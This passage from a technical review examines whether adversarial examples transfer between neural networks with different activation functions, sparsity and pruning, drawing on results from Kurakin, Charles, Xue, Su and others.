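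Some of the success rates are also odd enough to warrant caution. Targeted PGD transferred on 75% of attempts and untargeted PGD on only 46%, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues found that targeted examples from a single surrogate almost never produce the chosen label on another network. Klause and Bunzel also state that untargeted PGD succeeded on between 75% of attempts (on AlexNet) and 92% (on the largest RegNet), so its average could not be 46%. Several attacks succeeded on 92% to 94% of attempts after transfer, while attacks on the network they were made for succeeded on only about 87%.

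Even if the figures are right, the study covers a narrow range. All 20 networks are convolutional, and their standard versions use ReLU. A weak correlation among them does not rule out a large difference between convolutional networks and transformers, but it does suggest that similarity helps little in choosing among ordinary convolutional surrogates. Network size seemed to matter more. AlexNet was the best surrogate for eight of the 14 attacks. The largest RegNet was the worst surrogate for eight and the easiest target for all 14.

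### Transfer in one direction

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) studies one-way transfer between two very different kinds of model, support vector machines and ReLU networks. Its support vector machines are linear and label an input x by the sign of w·x + b. Among the linear classifiers that separate the training data, the maximum-margin classifier has the boundary farthest from the nearest training points.

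They first proved that linear classifiers must share a weakness if they fit the same data. They call a direction adversarial if moving far enough along it changes the label, and they set no limit on the distance. The maximum-margin classifier has weights w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of training point xᵢ (+1 or −1), no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Any other linear classifier that gets all the points right satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0. Multiplying this by αᵢ and summing over the points gives

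w·w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0,

since the terms with b add up to zero. So moving a positive point along −w\* lowers the output of every such classifier until its label changes. This is a precise version of the idea that shared data cause shared failures, because it makes no assumption about how the classifiers were trained.

A second theorem covers linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points from the same source. Suppose each classifier is correct by a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ρ of its own sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n², one direction works on both classifiers for at least

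(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each sample, where B limits the length of the weights and R the length of the inputs. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 5, that is at least 6,786 of the 10,000 points.

Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights. The output of such a network is a convex function of the input, so the inputs that it labels −1 form a convex region. If a straight path from one point in this region leaves it, a path in the same direction from any other point in the region does too. Moving a negative input far enough in the direction from any negative training point to any positive one therefore changes its label in every such network that fits the data. The same is true of every linear classifier that fits the data, because its negative region is also convex.

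The reverse doesn't always hold. Take two positive training points, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and one negative point, (0, −1). The maximum-margin classifier uses only the second coordinate, so its adversarial direction at the negative point is (0, 1). Charles and colleagues give a ReLU network that is meant to resist this direction, but it mislabels two of the three points. A simpler network proves the same thing:

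f(u, v) = max(0, u − ½) + max(0, −u − ½),

with the label +1 if f is positive and −1 otherwise. It classifies all three points correctly and ignores the second coordinate, so no movement along (0, 1) can change its label. But the direction from (0, −1) to (1, 1), which is (1, 2), changes both coordinates. Both classifiers change their label just after the halfway point.

The two classifiers fit the data equally well but use different features, so an attack on one feature fails against the classifier that uses the other. The theorem proves only that a transferable direction exists, not that attacks on ReLU networks transfer. In this example, both of the network's units are inactive at (0, −1), so its gradient there is zero and a gradient-based attacker wouldn't find the direction (1, 2).

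Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines on MNIST, each on 10,000 random images. They made adversarial examples on every model with 40 gradient steps, at budgets from 0.01 to 0.40 per pixel. Examples from the neural networks fooled the support vector machines much more often than random noise did. Examples from the support vector machines fooled the neural networks only slightly more often than noise did.

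This asymmetry fits poorly with the claim that ReLU surrogates suit only ReLU targets. Examples from ReLU networks transferred to a linear model, which is perfectly smooth, but transfer was weak when the linear model was the surrogate. However, the models also differ in depth and in how well they can fit the data, so the experiment does not establish what effect the activation has.

Charles and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may transfer better from complex models to simple ones. Most of the other evidence on complexity suggests the opposite. Klause and Bunzel found that small networks were the best surrogates, and Demontis and colleagues found the same for strongly regularised models. The clearest conflict is with Wu, Zhu and colleagues, whose best surrogate for an eight-layer network on MNIST had no hidden layers. Differences in the target networks and the number of attack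 steps may explain part of the disagreement. Regularisation may matter too. Charles and colleagues don't report how strongly they regularised their support vector machines, and a weakly regularised linear model can fit noise in its 10,000 training images. Its gradient then points partly along patterns that no other model has learned.

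## Does transfer fall when only the activation function differs?

An experimenter can test whether mismatched activations weaken transfer by training one architecture several times, changing only the activation function, and attacking each network with adversarial examples made on the others. Kurakin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind and found no drop in transfer when a ReLU surrogate attacked a target with a smooth activation, but they left out one of the comparisons needed to settle the question.

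### Poor surrogates, hard targets and mismatches

The surrogate and the target can each be ReLU or smooth, so a full experiment measures four transfer rates. A low rate from ReLU to smooth could occur because ReLU networks are poor surrogates against any target, because smooth networks are hard targets for any surrogate, or because the two activations are mismatched. Only a mismatch would make the rate lower than the first two effects together predict. The table gives invented figures for each case.

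| Surrogate → target | If ReLU surrogates are poor | If smooth targets are hard | If there is a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU → ReLU | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| ReLU → smooth | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Smooth → ReLU | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Smooth → smooth | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The rate from ReLU to smooth is 40% in every case, so it can't distinguish between them. Write RS for the rate from a ReLU surrogate to a smooth target, and RR, SR and SS for the other three. If the effects of surrogate and target simply add up, RS should equal RR + SS − SR. The shortfall is

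M = RR + SS − SR − RS.

M is zero if ReLU surrogates are poor or smooth targets are hard, and 20 points in the mismatch column.

To choose a surrogate for a smooth target, an attacker only needs to compare transfer from a ReLU network (RS) with transfer from a smooth one (SS). Measuring SS requires two separately trained smooth networks, because testing adversarial examples on the network that produced them doesn't measure transfer.

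### Inception v3 with ReLU and with ELU

Besides the two ReLU copies of Inception v3 described earlier, Kurakin and colleagues trained a third copy with ELU. The ELU network classified 78.0% of unmodified ImageNet images correctly, about the same as the ReLU version, so a difference in accuracy can't distort the comparison. They again used 1,000 images and ε = 16, and I-FGSM took 20 steps of one brightness level each. The table shows the transfer rates.

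| Surrogate | Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterated, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, copy A | ReLU, copy B | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| ReLU, copy B | ReLU, copy A | 58% | 41% | 15% |
| ReLU, copy A | ELU | 58% | 45% | 13% |
| ReLU, copy B | ELU | 59% | 40% | 13% |
| ELU | ReLU, copy A | 56% | 44% | 12% |
| ELU | ReLU, copy B | 58% | 44% | 11% |

The ReLU surrogates averaged 57% against each other and 58.5% against the ELU network with FGSM, and 43.5% and 42.5% with I-FGSM. The attack success rates were similarly close, at 52% and 53.5% with FGSM and 50.5% against both kinds of target with I-FGSM.

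Kurakin and colleagues also tested Inception v4, a larger ReLU network with a related design. FGSM examples made on it fooled the two ReLU copies of Inception v3 at rates of 50% and 54%, and the ELU network at 52%. With I-FGSM the rates were 35% and 39% for the ReLU copies and 37% for the ELU network, so the ELU network's rate was exactly halfway between the other two both times. Changing the architecture had a larger effect than changing the activation function. When the two ReLU copies attacked Inception v4 instead of each other, their average transfer rate fell by 8 points with FGSM and 12 with I-FGSM.

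The ELU network was no better as a surrogate either. This is awkward for the gradient-truncation account, because ELU's slope is never exactly zero and an ELU surrogate should therefore produce a more useful gradient. Its examples fooled the ReLU copies at average rates of 57% with FGSM and 44% with I-FGSM, almost the same as the ReLU copies achieved against each other. (Truncation in the max-pooling layers remains, whichever activation the network uses.)

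Kurakin and colleagues also counted top-5 errors, where an image counts as wrong only if the true label isn't among the network's five highest-scoring labels. By this measure, the FGSM attack success rate was 28% or 29% both between the ReLU copies and from ELU to ReLU. The transfer rate was lower from ELU to ReLU (44% or 45%) than between the ReLU copies (50% or 51%) because its denominator, the number of examples that fool the surrogate, was larger for ELU. FGSM caused top-5 errors on 55% of images when it attacked the ELU network itself and on 46% for each ReLU copy.

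The experiment could easily have missed a 3-point fall in transfer, but a 10-point fall would be hard to reconcile with its results. The surrogate gets about 22% of images wrong before any attack, so only about 430 of the 1,000 images count towards an FGSM transfer rate. This gives a single rate a margin of error of about five points either way. The difference between the averages for ReLU and ELU targets has a similar margin, or about four points with I-FGSM. These margins cover only the choice of images. The experiment included only one ELU network, and another random start might have given different rates.

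The experiment also has no pair of separately trained ELU networks, so M remains unknown. With the FGSM averages, M would be SS − 58.5 points. If adversarial examples transferred between two ELU networks at 70%, M would be 11.5 points, and an attacker with an ELU target would do better to train an ELU surrogate. The other three cells give no evidence of this, since two ReLU networks gained nothing from sharing an activation, but the results don't exclude it.

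ELU is also a mild test of smoothness because it equals ReLU for every positive input, whereas the slopes of softplus, SiLU and GELU differ from ReLU's on both sides of zero. Nobody seems to have published all four rates for any of those three activations or for tanh. Studies of attacks such as ConBP and BPA don't provide them, because these attacks soften only the slopes. The published networks that Hwang and colleagues compared differ in training recipe as well as activation.

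### An early claim that ReLU examples fail elsewhere

The idea that adversarial examples from ReLU networks fail to fool networks with other activations goes back at least to Krotov and Hopfield's *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). Their models store 2,000 learned patterns and compare an image with each of them. A function that is xⁿ for positive x and zero otherwise determines how much each match counts. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains that such a model is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, whose activation is the derivative of this function. At n = 2, the derivative is 2·max(0, x), which is twice ReLU. At n = 30, it is proportional to x²⁹ for positive x.

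The power changes what the network responds to. Suppose an image matches one stored pattern with strength 1 and five others with strength 0.5 each. Together, the five weaker matches count for 2.5 times as much as the strong one at n = 2, but only about a hundred-millionth as much at n = 30. An attacker who slightly strengthens many weak matches can therefore mislead the n = 2 model but not the n = 30 model. Krotov and Hopfield found that the stored patterns changed accordingly, from features that several digits share at small n to whole prototypes of a single digit at large n.

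They trained models with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST, with error rates between 1.44% and 1.80% on unmodified digits. For each of 10,000 test images, they followed the gradient towards the label the surrogate ranked second and stopped one step after the surrogate's classification changed. The model with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the examples made with the n = 2 and n = 3 models, but examples made with the n = 30 model fooled those two models.

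Smoothness doesn't separate the models that resisted from those that failed, so this result supports the claim about ReLU less well than it appears to. At n = 3 the activation is proportional to x² for positive x, and its slope has no jump. Even so, adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the models with n = 2 and n = 3.

The attack also gives an advantage to target models that need large changes before they err. Krotov and Hopfield set no common perturbation budget, and they changed each image only slightly more than was needed to fool its surrogate. The changes looked like faint speckle at n = 2 or 3, but at n = 30 the resulting images looked like blends of two digits, which people might misread too. A target that is hard to fool will resist faint speckle whatever activation function the surrogate uses, so these results are at least as consistent with a robust target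 as with a mismatch between activation functions.

Later reviews limit the claim further. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the approach as one in a series of attempts to make networks more robust by using more nonlinear activations, and notes that the higher powers reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* warns that the robustness of these models doesn't extend to arbitrary networks with high-power activations.

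Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Transferability between Kolmogorov-arnold Networks*, found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between different Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. They attribute this to overfitting to each network's basis functions, the simple curves from which these networks build activation functions whose shapes they learn. Common families of basis functions, such as cubic splines and Chebyshev polynomials, are smooth. If the explanation is right, transfer can be poor between two smooth networks because their activations have different shapes, even without the jump in ReLU's slope.

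### A smooth copy of a ReLU network

A smooth activation can't protect a target by itself, and proving this requires no experiment. Take a trained ReLU network and replace every ReLU with softplus, keeping the weights. With sharpness β, the gap between the two functions is

softplus(z) − max(0, z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(−β|z|)).

The gap between softplus and ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals (ln 2)/β. At β = 100, the gap is at most 0.007. For any β, it falls to 1% of its maximum at |z| = 5/β.

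The gaps accumulate from layer to layer. Neither function has a slope above 1, so a unit's output is off by at most the error in its input plus its own gap. If the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most a, then after L hidden layers an output is off by at most

((ln 2)/β)·(a + a² + ⋯ + a^L).

*Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) derives a bound of this kind for one type of network used in control systems. With three hidden layers, a = 2 and β = 100, the bound is 0.097. If an adversarial example makes the ReLU network score a wrong label more than 0.194 above the true one, it must also fool the copy, because each score differs between the two networks by at most 0.097. Raising β extends the guarantee to examples with smaller margins.

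For deep networks the bound is far too pessimistic. With 15 layers and a = 10, the sum in brackets is about 10¹⁵. Actual copies are much closer to the original than this implies, because few units are close to zero and their errors partly cancel. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) compared maps of how strongly each pixel affects the output for a trained ReLU network and its softplus copies. At large β the copies approximated the original well. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) cites a proof that the outputs and such first-order measures of a pixel's influence change very little.

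The argument also applies to targets trained separately from the surrogate. Suppose that examples from a ReLU surrogate fool a separately trained ReLU target. If we replace the target's ReLU with softplus at a high enough β, nearly all of those examples will still fool it, even though its activation is now smooth. So there can be no general rule that examples from ReLU networks fail on networks with smooth activations.

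But the argument stops at networks that someone has trained independently with a smooth activation. Those have different weights and may have learned different features. One might hope to rescue it by rescaling, because softplus functions with different sharpness are stretched versions of each other:

softplus_β₁(z) = (β₂/β₁)·softplus_β₂(β₁z/β₂).

A softplus network with β = 1 can therefore reproduce one with β = 100 exactly if its first-layer weights and hidden biases are 100 times as large and its output weights are one-hundredth as large. If training produced such weights, a network trained at β = 1 would behave almost like a ReLU network.

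*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained from scratch at different β ended up with very similar weight sizes, so they weren't rescaled copies of each other. Only an experiment can show how well adversarial examples from ReLU networks transfer to them. Kurakin and colleagues also trained the Inception v3 network with ELU independently, and the ReLU examples did transfer to it.

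### Networks with an activation that is flat everywhere

If jumps and zero slopes make a network a poor surrogate, the effect should be greatest for the sign function. It returns −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, so its output jumps at zero and its slope is zero everywhere else. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (Xue, Xie and Roshan, 2020) compared networks that used the sign function with ones that used the smooth sigmoid.

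The sign and sigmoid networks differed in their loss as well as their activation function. Xue and colleagues trained the sign networks on the 01 loss, which counts mistakes regardless of their size, and the sigmoid networks on the logistic loss, which grows smoothly as an answer gets worse. Both kinds of network had one hidden layer of 20 units. The study also included two linear classifiers, which had no hidden units. One used the 01 loss and the other used the hinge loss, which also depends on the size of a mistake.

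The table shows the reported accuracy after the attack in distinguishing two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.0625 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Source of the images | Linear, hinge loss | Linear, 01 loss | Sigmoid network | Sign network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.2% | 81.1% | 88.7% | 84.2% |
| Linear, hinge loss | 0% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 70.1% |
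| Linear, 01 loss | 76% | 0.8% | 86% | 84.5% |
| Sigmoid network | 0% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 63.7% |
| Sign network | 81.7% | 80% | 88.5% | 66.9% |

Adversarial examples from the sign network barely affected the sigmoid network, which still classified 88.5% correctly. This appears to be an extreme case of the transfer failure that the claim about ReLU predicts.

However, the attack on the sign network was weak. A sign network has no useful gradient, so Xue and colleagues tried a signed step against one hidden unit at a time and kept the first that caused an error. The sign network still had 66.9% accuracy under this attack, so the examples are a poor test of transfer because they often failed on their own surrogate.

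The linear classifiers are a better control because they have no hidden units, so the activation can't matter, yet the same gaps appear. Examples from the linear 01-loss classifier reduced its own accuracy to 0.8% but left the hinge-loss classifier at 76% and the sigmoid network at 86%. Examples from the hinge-loss classifier reduced the sigmoid network to 0.5% but the linear 01-loss classifier only to 41.3%.

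The results also do not follow the pattern expected from a mismatch between surrogate and target. Examples from the linear 01-loss classifier had no effect on the sign network, although both models used the 01 loss. In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues trained a linear 01-loss surrogate to imitate its target, and the surrogate's examples were ineffective even against another linear 01-loss classifier. Models trained on the 01 loss were poor surrogates for every target and relatively hard to attack with examples from any surrogate.

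Xue and colleagues attribute the poor transfer mostly to outliers, meaning unusual training images that no simple boundary classifies correctly. With the hinge loss, a badly misclassified outlier tilts the boundary towards itself, whereas with the 01 loss it counts as only one mistake and the boundary stays put. They point out that transfer was better on MNIST, which should have few such images, but this was true in only one direction. On MNIST, with a larger perturbation budget of 0.3, examples made using the hinge-loss classifier cut the linear 01-loss classifier's accuracy to 8.1%, but examples made using the 01-loss classifier left the hinge-loss classifier's accuracy at 97%.

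The training method may explain more of this asymmetry. The search for 01-loss weights starts from random values and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step on CIFAR-10, it tries changing 128 randomly chosen weights by a small fixed amount, one at a time, and keeps only the best change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at least two thirds of a linear classifier's weights would keep their random starting values. A signed step would follow random signs at those pixels, which would fool only this classifier. However, Xue and colleagues also tried a surrogate and a target with the same random seed, and the examples still failed to transfer, which counts against this explanation.

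They offer one explanation based on the activation. A small move towards a hidden unit's boundary changes a sigmoid's output gradually, and several such changes can add up to an error. A sign unit's output doesn't change until the input crosses the boundary, which could make sign networks harder to fool. In a further test with a smooth surrogate trained to imitate each target, the sign network kept 58% accuracy and the sigmoid network kept 7%. Because the non-smooth network was the more resistant one, this result doesn't support the idea that smooth activations protect a target from ReLU surrogates.

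### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Much of the case against ReLU comes from research on training networks to resist direct attack, rather than on transfer. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that Xie and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as softplus and SiLU during adversarial training on ImageNet, and that this improved robustness without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. They proposed that smooth activations let the attack used in training find harder examples and also give better weight updates.

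In this procedure, the attack uses the gradient of the network being attacked, so the surrogate and the target are the same network. A better gradient makes the training examples harder for that network, and learning from them makes it more robust. The procedure does not measure how well examples made on a separately trained ReLU network would work against it. If smooth adversarial training produces more robust networks, the most likely consequence for transfer is that they are harder targets for every surrogate, whether ReLU or smooth.

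Even the gain in robustness is less consistent than the first results suggested. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested several activations on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. SiLU did best, beating ReLU by 0.8 points in ordinary training and by 1.13 points with extra unlabelled images. The ranking of the other activations changed between the two settings, and smoother activations didn't consistently make networks more robust. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier tried tanh, which is smooth, in adversarial training on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on unmodified images and by 10 to 20 points on one-step adversarial examples.

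*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU with ten alternatives, seven of them smooth, in 66 runs of adversarial training. Most alternatives beat ReLU either on unmodified images or under attack, but none beat it on both. The runs used FGSM, a weak attack, to measure robustness, so small differences in the ranking may not hold against stronger attacks.

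The ELU experiment suggests that a gradient that works better against its own network may help little against another. When FGSM attacked each network directly, it caused errors on 70% of images for the ELU network and on 65% and 66% for the two ReLU copies. This difference would be expected if the ELU network's gradient remained a better guide over a large step, but the network could also just be easier to fool. The ELU network's examples caused errors on 53% and 55% of images when transferred to the ReLU copies, compared with 52% for examples transferred between the ReLU copies.

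## Does sparsity help or hinder transfer?

ReLU returns zero for every negative input, so many units in a ReLU network output zero for any given image, while units with a smooth activation almost never do. The sparsity these zeros create could be another reason ReLU networks make poor surrogates. But researchers use "sparsity" to mean several things, and most experiments on sparsity and transfer changed a network's weights rather than the number of units that output zero.

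### Four kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of units whose output is zero for a given input. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, report that only 10% or 20% of units had a non-zero output in the fully connected blocks of the transformers they trained, and that convolutional networks are less sparse. Gradient sparsity is the share of units whose slope is zero, and these zero slopes cause gradient truncation. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, usually because someone has pruned the network by removing the weights or units that seemed least useful. A sparse perturbation changes only a few pixels.

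Activation sparsity and gradient sparsity coincide in a ReLU network, but not in one that uses GELU or SiLU, because a ReLU unit with a negative input has zero output and zero slope.

| Input | ReLU output | ReLU slope | GELU output | GELU slope | SiLU output | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.142 | −0.088 |
| −1.28 | 0 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.125 | −0.278 | 0.000 |
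| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.170 | 0.001 | −0.241 | 0.157 |
| 0 | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Counting exact zeros is of little use for measuring sparsity in a GELU or SiLU network, because a unit's output and slope are zero at different inputs. A GELU unit passes no gradient at an input of about −0.75, where its output is most negative, but has a slope of 0.5 at an input of 0, where its output is zero. Measuring sparsity therefore requires a threshold for "nearly zero", and the result depends on the threshold and on whether one applies it to outputs or slopes.

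In a ReLU network, zero slopes can affect an attack, but zero outputs alone cannot. To see this, we can replace every max(0, z) in a fully connected network with max(0, z) + 1, then subtract from each bias in the next layer the sum of the weights feeding into that unit. No hidden unit now outputs zero, but the slopes are unchanged and the network computes exactly the same function, so every adversarial example works as before. Peng and colleagues also treat gradient sparsity as the more basic property, and found that activation sparsity can disappear in training while gradient sparsity remains stable.

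The input gradient can be dense even when most hidden units have zero slope, because a single active unit with a non-zero weight for every pixel is enough to give every pixel a gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies the input gradient, which adversarial training makes sparser. Its theory doesn't concern hidden units with zero slope.

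A sparse perturbation can transfer better than a dense one. In the three-pixel example from the first section, changing all three pixels raised the target's loss by only 0.5ε. Changing only the first pixel, where the surrogate's gradient is largest and the target's is 2, raises it by 2ε. On a real image, an attacker who changes only a few pixels loses the combined effect of many small changes, and so usually has to change each pixel more. Demontis and colleagues limited how many features their malware attack could change. The image experiments below let the attacker change every pixel.

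### Reliance on a few parameters

One argument that sparsity hinders transfer is that a perturbation may work through only a few routes in the surrogate and so fail on a target that lacks them. Suppose a perturbation could raise the loss through 100 routes, and the target has a 50% chance of having each one. If the whole effect comes through one route, the attack transfers half the time. If all 100 contribute equally, the target almost always gets between 35% and 65% of the effect. The attack then fools a target that needs only 30% of the effect to make an error nearly every time, but almost never fools one that needs 70%. Spreading the effect over many routes therefore helps against targets that are easy to fool, but can hurt against targets that need more of it.

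Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, a paper published at the CVPR conference in 2026, tested how far adversarial examples depend on a few of the surrogate's parameters. They scored each parameter θᵢ by

I(θᵢ) = (∂²J/∂θᵢ²)·θᵢ²,

where J is the loss at the finished adversarial example. The score estimates how much the loss would change if they set that parameter to zero. It comes from an old pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage.

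Researchers made targeted examples on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255, using up to 1,000 steps. For each example, they then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 0.5% of the network's parameters. Before any removal, ResNet-50 returned the target label for 98% to 99% of examples. Removing the lowest-scoring parameters changed this rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing the highest-scoring ones caused a large drop.

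The next table shows the success rates on ResNet-50 after this removal. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly importance is spread over the parameters, from 0 (evenly) to 1 (all on one parameter). The last column gives the average success rate on five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. Most of the attacks vary the image or the surrogate's internal features from step to step. For example, DI resizes the image and Admix mixes in other images.

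| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 without the top 0.5% | Gini coefficient | Average success on the six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 16.0% | 0.32 | 2.3% |
| ODI | 19.9% | 0.33 | 24.8% |
| RDI | 28.6% | 0.30 | 9.2% |
| Admix | 29.9% | 0.12 | 17.1% |
| SI | 31.9% | 0.21 | 18.4% |
| BSR | 36.7% | 0.25 | 17.7% |
| CFM | 51.3% | 0.19 | 32.2% |
| RaPA | 64.5% | 0.08 | 45.0% |

Examples that survived the removal also tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.86 across the eight attacks. The exception is ODI, whose examples relied more heavily on a few parameters than those of almost any other attack but transferred better than all except those of CFM and RaPA. An attack can therefore transfer fairly well without spreading its effect over more parameters.

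The removal test also needs a comparison with ordinary photographs. If unmodified photographs lost their labels just as often when the top 0.5% of parameters for each one were removed, the test would show that ResNet-50 depends on a few parameters for every image, adversarial or not. Su and colleagues observe that masking the most important parameters quickly degrades the surrogate.

### Random pruning during the attack

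RaPA (random parameter pruning attack) is meant to reduce this reliance. Before each gradient computation, it sets randomly chosen parameters in the surrogate's fully connected and normalisation layers to zero. With ResNet-50, each parameter in these layers has a 5% chance of being set to zero. At every step, the attacker computes gradients on five pruned versions of the surrogate and uses their average to update the adversarial example.

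Su and colleagues compared RaPA with eleven other attacks, giving each the same number of gradient computations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RaPA's average success rate on the six targets in the last column of the table was 45.0%, compared with 33.3% for FTM, the best earlier attack. With DenseNet-121, RaPA averaged 40.3% and FTM 22.8%. These rates are high for targeted attacks from a single surrogate, which almost never succeeded in the early tests by Liu and colleagues.

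To explain the gain, Su and colleagues average the loss over all random selections. If each parameter has a probability p of removal, they get approximately

J(θ) + (p(1 − p)/2)·Σᵢ I(θᵢ).

An attacker who minimises this average also has to keep the importance scores low, but this explanation doesn't work for the paper's main experiment. As a single weight of a trained ReLU network such as ResNet-50 varies, each output score follows straight lines that meet at corners. The experiment used the logit loss, which is the chosen label's score with the sign reversed, so the loss's second derivative is zero except at the corners, and the added term vanishes. For the same reason, the importance score is useful on this network only with a different loss or an approximation. Random pruning may still spread the reliance, but only through effects that the formula leaves out, such as units switching on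 or off.

RaPA's success also depends on which layers it prunes. Averaged over 16 models, success was 72.1% when it pruned only ResNet-50's normalisation layers, 65.1% when it pruned only the convolutions, and 72.4% in the standard version. Each parameter in a normalisation layer scales or shifts a whole channel, so most of the benefit comes from disturbing whole channels at random rather than cutting individual connections.

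RaPA is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity itself. It prunes only about 5% of the parameters in the affected layers, and it makes a new random selection for each gradient computation. The attacker is in effect fooling many slightly different networks at once, which is known to improve transfer. Pruning the same randomly chosen parameters throughout the attack would show whether pruning helps without this variety.

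The gain also appears when the surrogate is ViT, which uses GELU instead of ReLU. With ten convolutional networks as targets, RaPA averaged 51.2% and the next best attack 40.1%. If adversarial examples rely too heavily on a few parameters, they seem to do so on GELU networks as well.

Earlier pruning attacks protected the important weights instead. In *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) took the 70% of weights with the smallest absolute values and dropped each with a probability of one half, so about 35% of the connections were missing at each step. They kept the large weights because they reasoned that the surrogate would no longer represent the chosen label well without them. Using several convolutional surrogates at once, they reached an average targeted success rate of 81.3% on other convolutional networks. In the harder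 tests by Su and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and mostly transformers as targets, the same method averaged 12.1%.

MUP, which also masks only unimportant parameters, averaged 20.7% in those tests, compared with 9.2% for RDI, the attack it builds on. Reliance on the most important parameters doesn't easily explain this gain, since MUP leaves those in place. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that removing unimportant units helps by smoothing the surrogate's decision boundary. They combined pruning with a new way of averaging gradients and raised average untargeted success from 87.9% to 94.5%, but this figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

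### A pruned copy of a language model

The pruning attacks vary the surrogate from step to step, whereas He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested fixed pruned surrogates in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. To make adversarial training more efficient, they worked with the language model Pythia-1.4B, which they used to classify film reviews (IMDB) or detect spam (EnronSpam). They removed a share of the units in its fully connected blocks, computed perturbations on this smaller copy, and trained the full model to resist them. Then they attacked the full model directly.

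The table shows how often the final attack succeeded. A lower rate means that the perturbations from the pruned copy were better training material.

| Units removed from the surrogate | IMDB | EnronSpam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 89% | 76% |

Removing a quarter of the units made the surrogate 18 points better on EnronSpam and seven points worse on IMDB. Removing half made it much worse on both. The attack set had only 100 texts, so the seven-point difference on IMDB could easily be noise. The improvement on EnronSpam is too large for the choice of texts to explain, though another training run might have given a different result.

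He and colleagues found that which units they removed mattered more than how many. They scored each unit by its activation times its gradient and kept the highest-scoring ones. When they removed a random 25% instead, the final attack on the IMDB model succeeded 95% of the time, as often as when they removed 75% by score. This is consistent with the success of random pruning in RaPA, which removes far fewer parameters at a time and averages over many selections. Removing the same random quarter of the units throughout damages the surrogate in the same way at every step.

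He and colleagues suggest that moderate pruning can remove noisy units that have little to do with the task. Their theorem bounds how much worse a step computed on the pruned copy can be than one computed on the full model. The bound grows with the total score of the missing units and is lowest when none are missing, so the theorem doesn't predict any benefit from pruning.

These results are also weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. The success rates measure how well the full model resisted an attack after training, and perturbations that transfer less well could still be better for training. The surrogate was also part of the target, with the same weights, whereas an attacker's surrogate is normally a separately trained network. Pythia uses GELU, so the study doesn't involve ReLU's silent units.

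### Pruned targets

An attacker may have the full version of a network while the target is a pruned version on a phone or other small device. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tested this situation on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional architectures. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters, retrained the networks briefly, and attacked them with examples made on unpruned networks. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet50 after they removed the filters with the smallest weights. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error.

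| Filters removed | Unmodified images | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.4% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 82.0% | 72.7% | 40.4% | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 70.4% | 60.4% | 33.8% | 13.0% | 8.3% |

Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning has little effect on robustness. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rises and falls by about as much as accuracy on unmodified images, which fits their conclusion.

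The PGD and FGSM figures are weaker evidence because the perturbation budgets were so large, at 0.3 and 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PGD could change each pixel by nearly five times the common limit of 16/255. Accuracy fell to about chance for ten classes, where a difference between pruned and unpruned targets would hardly show.

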